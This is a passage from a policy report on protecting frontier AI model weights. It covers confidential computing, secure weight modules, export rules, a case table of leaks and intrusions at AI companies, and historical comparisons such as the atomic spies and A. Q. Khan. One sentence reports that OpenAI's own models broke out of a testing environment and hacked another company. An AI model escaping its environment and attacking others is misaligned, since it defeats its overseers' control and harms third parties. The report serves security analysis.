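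As with any new holder, the copy adds a larger share of the combined risk when the original is well protected. If the developer in this example cuts its own risk to 1 percent, roughly two-thirds of the combined risk comes from the facility.

Copies within one cloud company are less independent than copies at different companies. Suppose a model runs in 20 data centers, each with a 0.2 percent yearly risk of theft through its own staff or building. The chance of at least one such theft in a year is 3.9 percent, and a 21st site would raise it. But a flaw in the company's central account system could expose all the sites, however many there were.

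Many developers also rely on cloud companies to house their original weights, so the originals are not clearly safer than the copies. Anthropic rents much of its computing power from Amazon and Google, and would still depend on their staff and buildings if it stopped selling Claude through their clouds. Selling through Amazon's Bedrock service adds accounts and machines that Anthropic does not directly control, but it does not involve a new company.

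A government's copy adds more ways to steal the weights than a cloud company's copy does, because it is kept in a different building and handled by different staff. It can also be harder for the developer to oversee. If someone copied o3 from Venado, Los Alamos National Laboratory would have to detect the theft, since OpenAI could hardly run its ordinary monitoring inside a classified network.

### Running a model without being able to read it

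The choice between sharing weights and protecting them would be easier if a partner could run a model without being able to read the weights. Ordinary encryption does not allow this, because it protects weights while they are stored on a disk or sent over a network, but the machine has to decrypt them to calculate with them.

Confidential computing is meant to close this gap. According to *AI Security Priorities*, it runs the model in an isolated area within the processor, known as a trusted execution environment, and encrypts the memory the model uses. In outline, a developer and a cloud company could use it like this:

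1. The developer encrypts the weights and sends them to the cloud company without the key.
2. A server starts in its protected mode, and its chip produces a signed record of the hardware and software that are running. This is called attestation.
3. The developer checks the record and releases the key only to the protected area of that server.
4. Customers' requests go in encrypted, the model answers them inside the protected area, and the answers come out encrypted.

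The cloud company's administrators can turn the server off, but they should not be able to read the weights. In Habryka's scenario, a team that stole the server would have an encrypted file but not the key to decrypt it. The method could also protect a copy in a customer's building, where the developer has even less control over who enters.

When *AI Security Priorities* appeared in July 2026, Microsoft and OpenAI were working on confidential computing for Azure, and Amazon and Anthropic were doing the same for AWS. The paper describes a substantial gap between demonstrations and production systems. Operators have trouble managing keys at scale, different chips produce attestation records in different formats, and security staff cannot easily investigate incidents inside an area designed to keep them out. Most of the work so far covers running models, so weights may still be exposed during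 training and fine-tuning.

*AI Security Priorities* warns that trusted execution environments were not built to withstand sustained attacks by highly capable adversaries. Even an advanced one depends on dozens of components, and a weakness in any of them can expose the weights. Hypothetically, if each of 30 components had an independent 0.5 percent chance of containing a flaw that a particular state knows how to use, that state would have a 14 percent chance of being able to exploit at least one.

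Some of those flaws would affect every developer and cloud company using the same maker's chips. The chip maker also usually controls the keys behind attestation, so a spy inside that company might help an unprotected server pass for a protected one. With confidential computing, a developer therefore has to trust fewer people at the cloud company but relies more on the chip maker.

### Secure weight modules

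*AI Security Priorities* also proposes a secure weight module, a device intended for SL5, the highest level of protection. The weights would stay inside sealed hardware that also does all the calculations. The device would have no operating system or general-purpose instructions. It would accept a request, run the model and return an answer.

Inside the device, one part of the memory would store the weights and another would handle requests and answers. Fixed connections between the two parts would let the processor use the weights without sending them out. A separate monitor would raise an alarm if the chip did anything unexpected, and the device would erase its secrets if someone tried to open it. An attacker would have far fewer parts to exploit than in a normal server, and engineers might be able to prove mathematically that some of the protections work.

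Nobody has built such a module yet. Similar devices already guard encryption keys, but they perform much simpler calculations than a large AI model requires. Existing standards for tamper resistance were not designed with state attackers in mind. Specialist companies estimate that hardware able to resist such attackers would take 18 months to four years to develop, and *AI Security Priorities* expects the full module to be several years from production. The paper suggests that the module should slow the model down by less than 10 percent.

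A secure module would not stop distillation, but its designers could make it harder by returning less information with each answer, adding a little noise and watching for suspicious patterns of questions. *AI Security Priorities* calls this an open problem for many uses of AI.

A module also wouldn't protect copies outside it. A developer needs usable weights to keep training a model, and a government that wants to adapt a model to its own work might refuse a device that can only run it. In the earlier example, putting the facility's copy in a module might cut its risk from 2 percent to 0.1 percent. The combined risk would then be 10.1 percent, almost all of it from the developer. Modules could therefore make copies held outside the developer nearly irrelevant to the total risk, but they can't bring the total below the developer's own risk.

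### The AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025, the US Commerce Department issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule, which lasted only a few months, covered where companies could store closed weights. Most of the debate was about its limits on exporting AI chips, but it also brought model weights under export control for the first time.

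The rule required a license to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, the same threshold that California later used in SB 53. It did not apply to published weights or to closed models weaker than the best published one. Companies based in the United States and 18 allied countries and territories could store weights abroad more freely if they met security conditions. The government said it aimed to let companies use such models around the world while keeping the weights from adversaries.

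The AI Diffusion Rule, unlike the EU's code of practice and SB 53, set conditions on the place where a copy was stored, regardless of who ran that place. A cloud company that wanted to host a powerful American model overseas would have had to meet a minimum standard. But because the rule was an export control, it did little to protect copies that stayed in the United States, such as the one at Los Alamos.

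The weight controls were never tested in practice. On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Commerce Department announced that it was rescinding the rule and would not enforce it. The department said the rule would have stifled American innovation, burdened companies with new requirements and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. It promised to replace the rule.

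Since then, US policy has relied mainly on chip controls and on arrangements with particular companies. Chip controls affect which foreign data centers can run a large model, but they do not set rules for protecting its weights. The June 2026 order on Anthropic's Mythos models dealt with who could use them, not with how cloud companies guard their copies. The security of copies overseas therefore depends largely on the contracts between developers and their hosts, which are private.

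## The record of leaks, intrusions and espionage at AI companies

Contracts governing outside copies of a model are private, so public cases are among the best evidence of how weights and other secrets get out. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) stated that there was no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. No frontier developer has confirmed one in the year since. The nearest case came in October 2026, when intruders at Fireworks AI, a company that runs models for other businesses, got access to some customers' unfinished models. Nobody has shown that any of those models was close to the frontier.

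Complete weights reached the public in two earlier cases. Bengio and colleagues presumably did not count these as thefts because the developers had voluntarily given the files to outsiders.

### Two leaks that followed sharing

Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four language models, in February 2023. It published a paper about them but gave the weights only to applicants it approved case by case, mostly researchers at universities, public bodies, nonprofits and company laboratories. The paper reported that the second-smallest model beat OpenAI's GPT-3, which was more than ten times its size, on most tests. About a week after the announcement, someone on the message board 4chan posted a link that let anyone download the weights. Meta asked websites to remove their copies, but it could not remove those on people's own computers.

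Only Meta and the applicants it approved were supposed to have the files, so the source was probably one of those applicants, or somebody who had lied on an application. Meta acknowledged that some people had tried to get around its approval process, but it has not publicly named the leaker.

With so many recipients, a leak was close to inevitable. If 1,000 people receive a file and each has a 0.5 percent chance of passing it on, the chance that at least one does is 99.3 percent. More careful vetting that halved each person's chance would lower that only to 91.8 percent.

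The second leak involved Mistral, a French developer that had given an early model to a few customers. In late January 2024, an anonymous user posted the weights of a model called "miqu" on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, and other users noticed that its answers resembled those of Mistral's models. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, confirmed within days that an employee of an early customer had leaked it. The file was a compressed version of an old model. Mensch asked the person who posted it to consider crediting Mistral.

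Mensch also said that the leaked version carried a watermark, a hidden mark that lets a developer recognize its own model. He did not say whether the mark also identified the customer. A developer that marks each customer's copy differently can tell whose copy leaked, which may discourage a customer's staff from publishing it. Such marks would do little to discourage a foreign intelligence service, which would keep the file secret.

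In both cases the developer's defenses made no difference, because the weights leaked from somebody else's copy. The weakest-link claim implies that extra copies create this risk. But Meta and Mistral gave recipients files they could store on their own machines, protected by little more than an agreement. A copy in one of Amazon's data centers is much better protected, so these leaks are a poor guide to how often cloud copies will leak.

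### Intruders and insiders at the developers

In early 2023, a hacker broke into an online forum where OpenAI's staff discussed their work, according to ITPro's *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach*. The hacker took details about the design of the company's technology, but apparently no training data, algorithms, research results or customer data. OpenAI told its staff and board that April but did not tell the public, because the hacker had taken nothing belonging to customers or partners and seemed to be an individual without government ties. The New York Times revealed the breach in July 2024.

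Leopold Aschenbrenner, one of the OpenAI employees worried about the company's security at the time, argued that a state such as China could just as easily have broken into the forum. That seems right, since a system that one person can get into is unlikely to stop an intelligence service. However, the forum contained know-how, not weights.

Google's best-known loss was also of know-how. Linwei Ding, a software engineer there, began copying confidential files in May 2022 and took more than 1,000 over about a year. The files described the chips, networking equipment and software that Google uses to train and run large AI models. Ding pasted the text into a note-taking program on a work laptop, turned the notes into PDF files and uploaded them to a personal account, which helped get them past Google's monitoring. During the same period, Ding became chief technology officer of one Chinese AI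 start-up and founded another. While Ding was in China, a colleague scanned Ding's badge at a Google building so that Ding would appear to be at work.

In January 2026, a jury in San Francisco convicted Ding of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. The espionage counts required prosecutors to show that Ding intended the theft to benefit the Chinese government or knew it would. The verdict did not mean that Chinese intelligence planned the theft, and Ding also had an obvious commercial motive.

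The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) points out that insiders start with working passwords and know where things are. It lists similar accusations involving source code against former engineers at Tesla and Yahoo. These companies would have been vulnerable to their own staff even if all their rivals and partners had been well protected.

On about September 30, 2026, OpenAI staff found a recording device plugged into the back of a television in a conference room that executives used. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Employee Charged Over Hidden Recording Device* (2026) gives the prosecutors' account. Someone had hidden the device in toilet paper about two days earlier, and its contents were encrypted. Security cameras had filmed an OpenAI engineer near the room on several dates, although the engineer had no permission to use it. On October 5 the engineer allegedly went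 in and seemed to look behind the television. The same day, security staff opened an unattended bag and found the engineer's wallet and a similar device.

The engineer, who joined OpenAI in July 2025, has pleaded not guilty. Officials say the aim was to capture sensitive conversations about OpenAI's technology, according to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026). The engineer is charged with intercepting conversations, not with working for a government. CBS News' *FBI arrests OpenAI employee for allegedly planting recording device in company offices* (2026) identifies the engineer as a Saudi national, but nationality is not evidence that a state was involved. OpenAI has seen no sign that anyone accessed its weights.

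Constantin reports that Anthropic, in the filing for its stock market listing, said people using false identities had applied for jobs there and that it expected more to do so. The company also warned that state-backed groups and competitors could pressure its employees.

### A state intrusion at Microsoft

Bengio and colleagues mention one intrusion that was clearly the work of a state, the infiltration of Microsoft's email systems. Starting in late November 2023, hackers whom the US and British governments link to Russia's foreign intelligence service tried common passwords on many accounts until they got into an old test account that had no second login step. They used that account to get into the email of senior leaders and of security and legal staff. Microsoft noticed in January 2024, about seven weeks after the attack began. In March it said the hackers had used what they found in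 the emails to get into some of its source code and internal systems.

At the time, Microsoft ran OpenAI's models in its cloud, so the victim was a holder of frontier weights. But the hackers were at first looking for what Microsoft knew about the hackers themselves, and the company has not reported that they reached any model. The case is still useful evidence of how a state operates, because Microsoft had one of the largest security budgets in the world and the hackers got in through a forgotten account. They exploited the least protected point within one company, rather than the least protected of several companies.

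### Ways in through suppliers

In April 2026, people without Anthropic's approval used the restricted model Claude Mythos Preview through an outside vendor's environment, where contractors had obtained an access key. The users did not get the weights.

Anthropic had another intrusion in October. The security start-up Cathedral said its AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems through another company's software in less than 12 hours and reached salary records and internal messages. Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion, which exposed some customers' contact and account details but no weights, source code or conversations with Claude. It accused Cathedral of overstating the risk and breaking the rules of Anthropic's program for reporting flaws. Cathedral replied that it had followed security research standards.

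An intrusion can happen without a person directing it. In July, O'Brien (2026) reported in *OpenAI blames hacking event on its AI models going rogue* that OpenAI's own models had broken out of a testing environment and hacked another AI company.

The Fireworks breaches came closer to exposing model weights. In the first, which the company found on October 6, intruders had used its internal credentials to get into a number of customers' accounts. According to Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026), Fireworks later said the breach had affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" for a limited set of accounts. Secrets are keys that let people and programs log in to other systems. 杨 (2026), in *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报*, describes the incomplete models as a few customers' unfinished weights.

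The second breach started at an outside cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' research machines. Attackers hit the provider on October 23 and used it to reach Fireworks' development machines the next day, according to *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026). A customer's data was therefore exposed by a security failure at a company the customer may never have heard of.

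Fireworks attributed the first breach to a criminal group that wanted money. It also linked the attacks to "LLMjacking", in which criminals steal access to AI models and resell it while the victim pays the bill. Google's security researchers have seen fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in a day. If the criminals wanted access to resell, they reached unfinished weights without having set out to steal a model. The weights may have had little value. Notion, a maker of workplace software, used Fireworks partly to run models that anyone can download, and other customers may have been adapting such models.

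Cursor, which makes programming tools, also traced a breach to a stolen Fireworks key (Rojas, 2026, *Cursor traces marketplace breach to stolen Fireworks AI credential*). On October 29, attackers replaced Anthropic's Claude Code extension in Cursor's marketplace with a malicious copy that tried to install a back door on developers' computers. The copy stayed there for about 11 hours and exposed up to 5,000 developers. If an engineer at a frontier developer had installed it, the attackers might have gained a foothold there too. The risks of different holders are not independent, because a hosting company's stolen key can expose the users of another company's product.

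### How many cases support the weakest-link claim

The table covers cases in which someone obtained, or allegedly tried to obtain, a model or a company's secrets. It leaves out distillation campaigns because they copy a model's abilities, not its weights. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026) describes such campaigns.

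| Holder and date | Route | Attacker | What got out | Was a partner the way in? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 2022–23 | Employee copied files | Linwei Ding, convicted | Trade secrets about chips and data centers | No |
| OpenAI, 2023 | Break-in at a staff forum | Apparently a private individual | Details of product design | No |
| Meta, 2023 | File shared with approved researchers | Unnamed leaker | Complete LLaMA weights | Yes |
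| Microsoft, 2023–24 | Old test account | Russian intelligence | Emails and some source code | No |
| Mistral, 2024 | File shared with an early customer | Customer's employee | Compressed weights of an old model | Yes |
| Anthropic, April 2026 | Vendor's environment | Unapproved users | Use of Mythos Preview, no weights | Yes |
| OpenAI, September–October 2026 | Hidden recording device | Engineer charged, pleaded not guilty | Unknown, no sign of access to weights | No |
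| Anthropic, October 2026 | Another company's software | Security researchers | Business data, no weights | Yes |
| Customers of Fireworks AI, October 2026 | Stolen credentials, then a breached cloud provider | Criminals in the first breach, unnamed in the second | Secrets, datasets and access to unfinished models | Yes |

In five of the nine cases, access came through a partner. That count overstates the support for the weakest-link claim, which is about the number of organizations that hold usable weights, because the vendor and the software supplier in the two Anthropic cases apparently held none. If Anthropic were the only frontier developer in the world and kept every copy of its weights on its own machines, it would still hire contractors and buy software, so the same intrusions could have happened.

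Of the nine cases, LLaMA, Mistral and, more weakly, Fireworks support the claim. In each, weights were exposed because a copy existed outside the organization that made or owned the model. The other six could have happened to a sole holder. Hacktron's break-in at OpenAI would be a tenth case, but it would not add to the three because OpenAI was the developer, not a host for somebody else's model.

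The three supporting cases are also the only ones in which outsiders are known to have gained access to weights. With so few cases this could be chance, but it fits the point that a copy held outside the developer gives thieves a second place to steal from. It also suggests that developers should worry more about who receives a copy than about how many rivals they have.

All three concern extra copies, though. No public case involves an attacker who failed against one developer and then stole a comparable model from a less protected competitor. A new developer may still make everyone less safe, but that claim rests on the reasoning about attack routes and unequal defenses, not on any known theft. There is also no public case like the one Habryka imagined, in which a cloud company's own staff take a partner's weights.

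### Why the public cases are a biased sample

The LLaMA and miqu leaks are known because the leakers posted the files publicly. A spy who copied weights from inside a developer would have good reason to stay quiet. Leaks by enthusiasts are therefore much more likely to become known than thefts by states, and enthusiasts mostly get weights from copies that someone has shared with them. This alone could explain why every known loss of weights involved a copy held outside the developer.

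For the same reason, the absence of a confirmed theft from a frontier developer is weak evidence. Suppose five developers each held closed frontier weights for three years (15 developer-years) and faced independent risks. The table shows how likely the public would be to hear of no theft.

| Yearly risk for each developer | If every theft becomes public | If one theft in four becomes public |
|---|---|---|
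| 5% | 46% | 83% |
| 10% | 21% | 68% |
| 20% | 4% | 46% |

If every theft became public, a record with no known thefts would make a 20 percent yearly risk of theft look unlikely. If only a quarter of thefts became public, such a record would be unsurprising even at that risk. Nobody knows what share becomes public, but RAND's interviews suggest that it is low for well-resourced attacks by states.

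Companies have their own reasons to keep quiet about a theft, which embarrasses them, worries customers and investors, and may invite lawsuits. OpenAI kept the forum breach from the public for more than a year, for reasons that would not be unusual in another industry. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) accept in *Frontier AI Auditing* that many security details should stay confidential. But outsiders who depend on what companies choose to publish cannot tell whether a company has softened or withheld bad news.

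The law does not fill this gap in the public record. California's SB 53 requires developers to report unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights only if it results in death or injury. A quiet theft by a foreign state would not cause either for some time, if ever. The EU's code of practice is stricter, requiring signatories to report a serious breach, including the loss of weights, within days. But the report goes to the EU AI Office, and the public may never see it.

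Even a company that wants to be open may not know what it has lost. Fireworks said in its first notice, on October 9, that intruders had reached internal secrets but that there was no sign they had reached account or model data. A month later it said they had also reached the billing records, the datasets and the unfinished weights. Notion learned on November 6, nearly two weeks after the second breach, that the attackers might have accessed its customers' data. These intruders were criminals who left fraudulent activity behind, and a careful state service would probably have been harder to trace.

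Only the Microsoft case was certainly a state operation, so any judgment about what states would do has to rely largely on the other cases. A route that worked for an amateur, such as a shared file or a contractor's key, is almost certainly open to an intelligence service too. But amateurs and criminals take what is within reach, so their choices are weak evidence of which holder a state would pick. The Russian hackers chose Microsoft for the information it had about them, even though many companies were less protected. A state that wants the best model may likewise target whoever has it.

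## Comparisons with other secrets held by one project or by many

AI companies have held frontier weights for only a few years, and a state that steals them has good reason to hide the theft. Older secrets are better documented, because archives have opened and some spies have confessed. Four cases with very different numbers of holders are useful comparisons: the atomic bomb, uranium centrifuges, business and telephone networks, and laboratory stocks of smallpox virus.

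These cases contain a lot of detail about how each secret got out, which helps in judging whether fewer holders would have kept it safe. We cannot use them to estimate how often such losses happen. People remember them because something went wrong, so the list leaves out secrets that stayed safe and thefts that nobody discovered.

### The Manhattan Project

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War, was a single program under one commander, General Leslie Groves. Its security staff listened to phone calls and read mail at Los Alamos, the laboratory in New Mexico that designed the bombs. Wellerstein (2015) points out in *Why spy?* that they caught no spies there.

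At least four people at Los Alamos passed secrets to the Soviet Union. *Espionage* (2014), by the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, describes three of them. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist, specialized in implosion, which sets off a plutonium bomb by squeezing its core with explosives. He gave a courier detailed information about the bomb. Theodore Hall, a 19-year-old physicist, handed over a report on the laboratory's scientists and the basic science of implosion. David Greenglass, an Army machinist who helped make molds for the explosives, supplied a crude sketch and 12 pages of notes.

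Historians confirmed the fourth spy, an Army technician named Oscar Seborer, only in 2019. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *The fourth atomic spy* (2021), Seborer had a limited view of the project, and Fuchs's information was almost certainly the most useful.

Los Alamos had several thousand staff, so roughly one in a thousand was a known spy. That is close to the 0.1 percent yearly chance of recruitment in this report's earlier examples, but it does not support using that figure for AI companies. The Los Alamos rate covers the whole war instead of one year, some of the spies volunteered, and the Manhattan Project is famous partly because spies got in.

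The first Soviet bomb, tested in August 1949, was essentially a copy of the American plutonium bomb. Soviet physicists had no plutonium to study during the war, the historian David Holloway explains in an interview with the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History (*David Holloway's Interview*). Fuchs told them about the bomb's design and about spontaneous fission in plutonium, a problem that was new to them.

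Estimates of the time this saved vary. The Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov put it at one or two years at most, according to Salon's *The spy who changed everything* (2017). In *Stalin and the Bomb*, Holloway estimated that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without any intelligence, which implies a saving of two to three years. The historian Michael Gordin doubts that the spies clearly saved any time, because Soviet scientists laboriously checked the information they sent, but he accepts that it removed a lot of uncertainty. Wellerstein thinks the saving is hard to quantify, for much the same reason.

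According to The Independent, Soviet designers had a detailed description of the bomb in June 1945 but still needed four years to copy it. Most of the work was producing the plutonium and uranium. By 1951 the Soviet program involved more than 600,000 people, about half of them mining or searching for uranium.

Stolen information could also mislead. Fuchs passed on early American ideas for a hydrogen bomb that turned out not to work. Holloway recounts in *New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets* that Soviet scientists kept trying to build such a design until early 1954. A thief with a model's weights can avoid both the long checking and the dead ends by running the model to see what it can do.

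Whether fewer holders would have kept the atomic bomb secret depends partly on whether Britain counts as a separate holder. *What's the Context?* (2020) reports that Fuchs received a British security clearance in 1941 to work on Britain's own atomic project and came to the United States in late 1943 with a British delegation. The Americans therefore let in their most damaging spy on a British clearance. Even before that, in October 1941, a Soviet agent in London had obtained a secret British report concluding that a bomb was feasible.

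If the United States had worked alone, it would probably have kept Fuchs out. But Hall, Greenglass and Seborer were Americans recruited by the project itself, and Hall, like Fuchs, gave Moscow information about implosion. Soviet intelligence had distrusted the 1941 report, so having two sources made the Soviets more confident that the design was not a trap. A sole American holder would have leaked less, and the Soviets might have taken longer to copy the bomb, but the secret would still have got out.

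The Manhattan Project is weaker evidence for Forethought's suggestion that a single large project may attract stronger attacks. Soviet intelligence also spied on the smaller British project, and it would have wanted the bomb regardless of how many teams were building it.

Putting everything in one project did not unify its security either. The FBI and Army intelligence shared responsibility for finding spies and were hostile to each other. Groves also worked hard to hide the project's cost from Congress, and later said that its security had focused on preventing leaks and indiscretions rather than finding disloyal staff. A merged AI project could have similar problems if several agencies guarded it and its leaders worried more about embarrassment than espionage.

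### A. Q. Khan and Urenco

In the early 1970s, Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands were jointly developing gas centrifuges through the company Urenco. These machines spin uranium gas to separate its isotopes and can be used to make fuel for power stations or material for bombs. Carnegie Endowment (2013) explains that all three governments were responsible for protecting the technology.

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a metallurgist from Pakistan, got access to the enrichment plant at Almelo through an ordinary job. He joined FDO, a subcontractor of Urenco's Dutch partner, in May 1972 and visited the plant within a week, according to a Carnegie Endowment timeline (2005). Security there was relaxed. The Christian Science Monitor's *The spread of nuclear know-how* describes a snack shop in the centrifuge building and workers without full clearance who regularly walked through. Khan's colleagues often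 saw him there with a notebook and thought nothing of it.

The Dutch government was slow to explain what it had lost. Kernenergie in Nederland's *Kamer krijgt zeer gekuiste versie van Khan-rapport* reports that an official inquiry could not prove that Khan had deliberately taken secrets or passed them to a foreign power, but considered it plausible that Pakistan had obtained them through him. Parliament received a heavily censored version of the inquiry's report. According to Kernenergie in Nederland, a Dutch radio program revealed in 2005 that officials had known since July 1979 that Khan had been able to copy the 4M, then a very advanced centrifuge, while he was at FDO.

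This case is the closest historical match to the weakest-link claim. Britain and West Germany could have guarded their own sites perfectly and still lost the technology, because the Netherlands let a subcontractor's employee see it. Khan could copy centrifuge designs at the subcontractor itself, FDO, so FDO was in effect another holder, unlike the vendors involved in the Anthropic intrusions, who apparently held no weights.

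A purely British or German program would have closed the route Khan used by keeping the secret away from the Dutch contractor FDO, but it would not have made the technology safe. Such a program might have had its own careless contractor, and according to the 2013 study by the Carnegie Endowment, Iraqi agents also stole Urenco's technology.

Khan, a foreign engineer, took an opportunity that his employer's poor controls gave him. Pakistan does not seem to have sent him to spy on the least protected of the three partners. The weakest-link claim is usually about attackers who search for an easy target, but a careless holder can also lose a secret to someone who was not looking for it.

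Urenco's members already had a rule that should have prevented this. *Part 1* (2021), an archival history of the affair, points out that Urenco's founding treaty required all three countries to agree before anyone from outside them saw the designs. The United States had pressed the Netherlands and others to classify centrifuge technology in the 1960s, partly because it feared that a foreigner might get access. A shared minimum standard, like those governments are now considering for AI companies, is of little use if each partner checks only its own compliance.

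The technology spread beyond Pakistan. In 2004 Khan confessed to selling nuclear technology to North Korea, Libya and Iran between 1986 and 1993. Britain and West Germany had agreed to share the technology with one partner, and four other countries eventually got some of it. Weights could spread much faster, because a buyer would receive a working file instead of having to build thousands of precision machines.

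### Cloud Hopper and Salt Typhoon

Two Chinese hacking campaigns help distinguish the danger of a weak holder from the danger of a weakness that many holders share. In one of them, Cloud Hopper, hackers broke into managed service providers, which run other organizations' computer systems remotely. In an indictment unsealed in December 2018, the US Department of Justice dated the campaign from about 2014 and charged two members of the hacking group APT10, Zhu Hua and Zhang Shilong, whom it linked to China's Ministry of State Security.

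A service provider needs wide access to its clients' systems, so hackers who controlled the provider could use that access to reach the clients. Axios' *DOJ indicts 2 Chinese agents for hacking U.S. organizations* (2018) calls the providers a gateway to trade secrets around the world. Its figure of more than 45 technology companies appears to count victims of a separate APT10 campaign to steal technology, not clients the hackers reached through providers.

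In Cloud Hopper, clients with excellent defenses and clients with poor ones could lose data through the same provider, so the security of the weakest client was not what mattered most. Halving the number of clients would have meant fewer victims, but it would not have made the provider any harder to enter. Simply counting AI developers could therefore be misleading, since five developers that depend on one cloud company could all lose their weights through it, while stealing from five with separate suppliers would probably take five separate break-ins.

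Salt Typhoon is a group that hacked telecommunications companies, among other targets. In August 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its partners in several countries warned that Chinese state hackers were keeping long-term access to networks across many industries, in activity that overlapped with Salt Typhoon's (CISA, 2025). More than 20 agencies signed the warning, according to TelecomTV's *Security agencies team up for Salt Typhoon warning*, which also mentions attacks on Canadian companies.

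The hackers used known flaws, some of them years old, in equipment at the edge of companies' networks. Decipher's *US Gov Links Private Chinese Firms to Salt Typhoon Hacks* (2025) says that agencies had not seen them use previously unknown flaws. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint cyber security advisory on worldwide network compromises* says that they also targeted the large routers that carry telephone companies' traffic, and then moved into other networks through trusted connections.

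Salt Typhoon therefore combines both dangers. Many companies had bought equipment with the same flaws, and those that were slow to install the maker's fix were the easiest to enter. Suppose each company independently has a 20 percent chance of leaving an important router unfixed. The chance that attackers find at least one opening is then 20 percent with one company, 67 percent with five and 89 percent with ten. If the companies' networks trust one another, attackers may also reach companies that installed the fix by going through a partner that didn't.

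This does not show that merging the telephone companies would have kept the hackers out. One large company would have had a single policy on installing fixes, but it would also have had many old routers, and a hacker who got in could have reached more customers at once.

These campaigns resemble weight theft more closely than the other cases do. The hackers copied data that its owners were still using, and the quantities are not far apart. APT10's campaign against technology companies took hundreds of gigabytes, and a frontier model's weights take up terabytes. The long stays are a particular concern because limiting outgoing data so that copying the weights takes 23 days works only if somebody notices the intruder within that time.

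### Smallpox stocks

Smallpox is the clearest case of deliberately reducing the number of holders. In 1975, laboratories in many countries stored the virus for research. The World Health Organization (WHO) was close to eradicating the disease, after which any remaining stock could start a new outbreak. *Smallpox, Monkeypox and Other Human Orthopoxvirus Infections* reports that 75 laboratories held the virus in 1975 and two held it by 1984, one in Moscow and one at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in Atlanta.

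Other counts differ slightly. *Smallpox*, a history of the eradication, reports that the number of laboratories fell from 76 to six by May 1980. *40 Years without Smallpox* lists four in 1981, in the United States, the Soviet Union, South Africa and Britain. So most of the reduction took about five years, and the rest took about four more.

An escape in Britain hastened this. The last natural case of smallpox occurred in Somalia in 1977. In 1978, Janet Parker, a photographer at a Birmingham medical school that did smallpox research, caught the disease and died. *Cases of high consequence infectious diseases identified in the UK, 1962–2023* reports that her mother also caught it but survived. Mortimer (2018), reviewing a book about the outbreak, describes a small, underfunded university group with an inadequate laboratory, doing work it should already have abandoned.

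If Birmingham had given up its stock a year earlier, this outbreak would not have happened. If each laboratory had, hypothetically, a 0.5 percent yearly chance of letting the virus escape, cutting the number of laboratories from 75 to two would reduce the yearly chance of at least one escape from 31 percent to 1 percent. The real improvement may have been larger, because the laboratories that kept the virus had far better facilities than Birmingham's.

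Having fewer laboratories hold smallpox would reduce theft less than it reduces accidents. Closing the Birmingham laboratory prevents any accident that might have happened there, but a spy who wants the virus can still try Atlanta. A thief probably faces a harder task than in 1975, because the two remaining laboratories are much harder to rob than a university medical school. Even so, the comparison works best for holders that might lose model weights through carelessness.

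Governments agreed to destroy the last two stocks as well but have not done so. The World Health Assembly, which governs the WHO, adopted the plan in 1996 and scheduled the destruction for 1999, according to *Modulating Vaccinia Virus Immunomodulators to Improve Immunological Memory*. The laboratories had permission to use the stocks for research on tests, drugs and safer vaccines. The Russian stock is now at Vector, a center in Siberia, and WHO experts inspect both sites every two years.

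The remaining risks include escape or theft from these two laboratories, and any undeclared stocks. A newer danger is that somebody might make smallpox from pieces of synthetic DNA, as researchers did in 2017 with infectious horsepox, a related virus. Guarding the laboratories would not prevent that, just as guarding every copy of a model does not stop a rival from training a comparable one.

### How well the cases fit model weights

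A thief can copy model weights without loss, their holders use them all the time, and the weights stop being among the best within months. None of the four cases has all three of these properties.

| Secret | What a thief still needs after copying or taking it | How much its holders use it | How long it stays valuable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb design | Plutonium or enriched uranium, and years of engineering | Constantly during the project | Decades |
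| Centrifuge design | Precision parts and a factory | Constantly, at plants and contractors | Decades |
| Data on hacked networks | Usually little | Constantly | Varies |
| Smallpox virus | Equipment and skill to grow it | Occasionally, for research | Indefinitely |
| Model weights | Chips and engineers to run the model | Constantly, for many customers | Months at the frontier |

Stealing model weights would probably help a state more than stealing bomb or centrifuge designs did. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* distinguishes explicit knowledge, which people can write down and copy, from tacit knowledge, which they mostly acquire by working with others. Spies could steal drawings, but the Soviet Union and Pakistan still had to learn how to build what the drawings showed. Weights already contain nearly everything the model learned in training, so a capable thief could be using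 them within days or weeks.

The smallpox solution is hard to copy because model weights are in constant use. Most laboratories gave up the virus when the disease was gone and they hardly needed it any more. An AI developer that gave up its weights would have nothing to sell, and a cloud company that returned its copies could no longer serve the customers who use them. Storing weights in fewer places is more realistic for old models and for government copies that few people use, although these are also the copies a state would least want to steal.

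AI companies' main advantage over the guardians of older secrets is that models age quickly. Khan was still selling nuclear technology in 1993, 18 years after leaving FDO, while a copy of a two-year-old model is already far behind the best. A frontier holder therefore does not have to keep its weights safe forever. According to Wellerstein, the better-informed generals defended atomic secrecy on similar grounds, arguing that it could not permanently deny other countries the bomb but could raise their costs and delay them.

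The least protected holder can cancel the delay that the other holders' security creates. Suppose four developers have comparable models, and a state that attacks all of them at once would need 18, 15, 12 and 3 months to steal their weights. The state has a frontier-class model after three months. By the time it could steal the best-protected developer's model, 15 months later, that model may no longer be worth taking.

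## What a stolen model is worth when rivals hold comparable ones

The claim that a theft matters less when rivals hold comparable models assumes that the state could already have used something nearly as good, so the theft saves it only a few months. If the state has no such alternative, the theft may save it years of research.

### Lead and misuse

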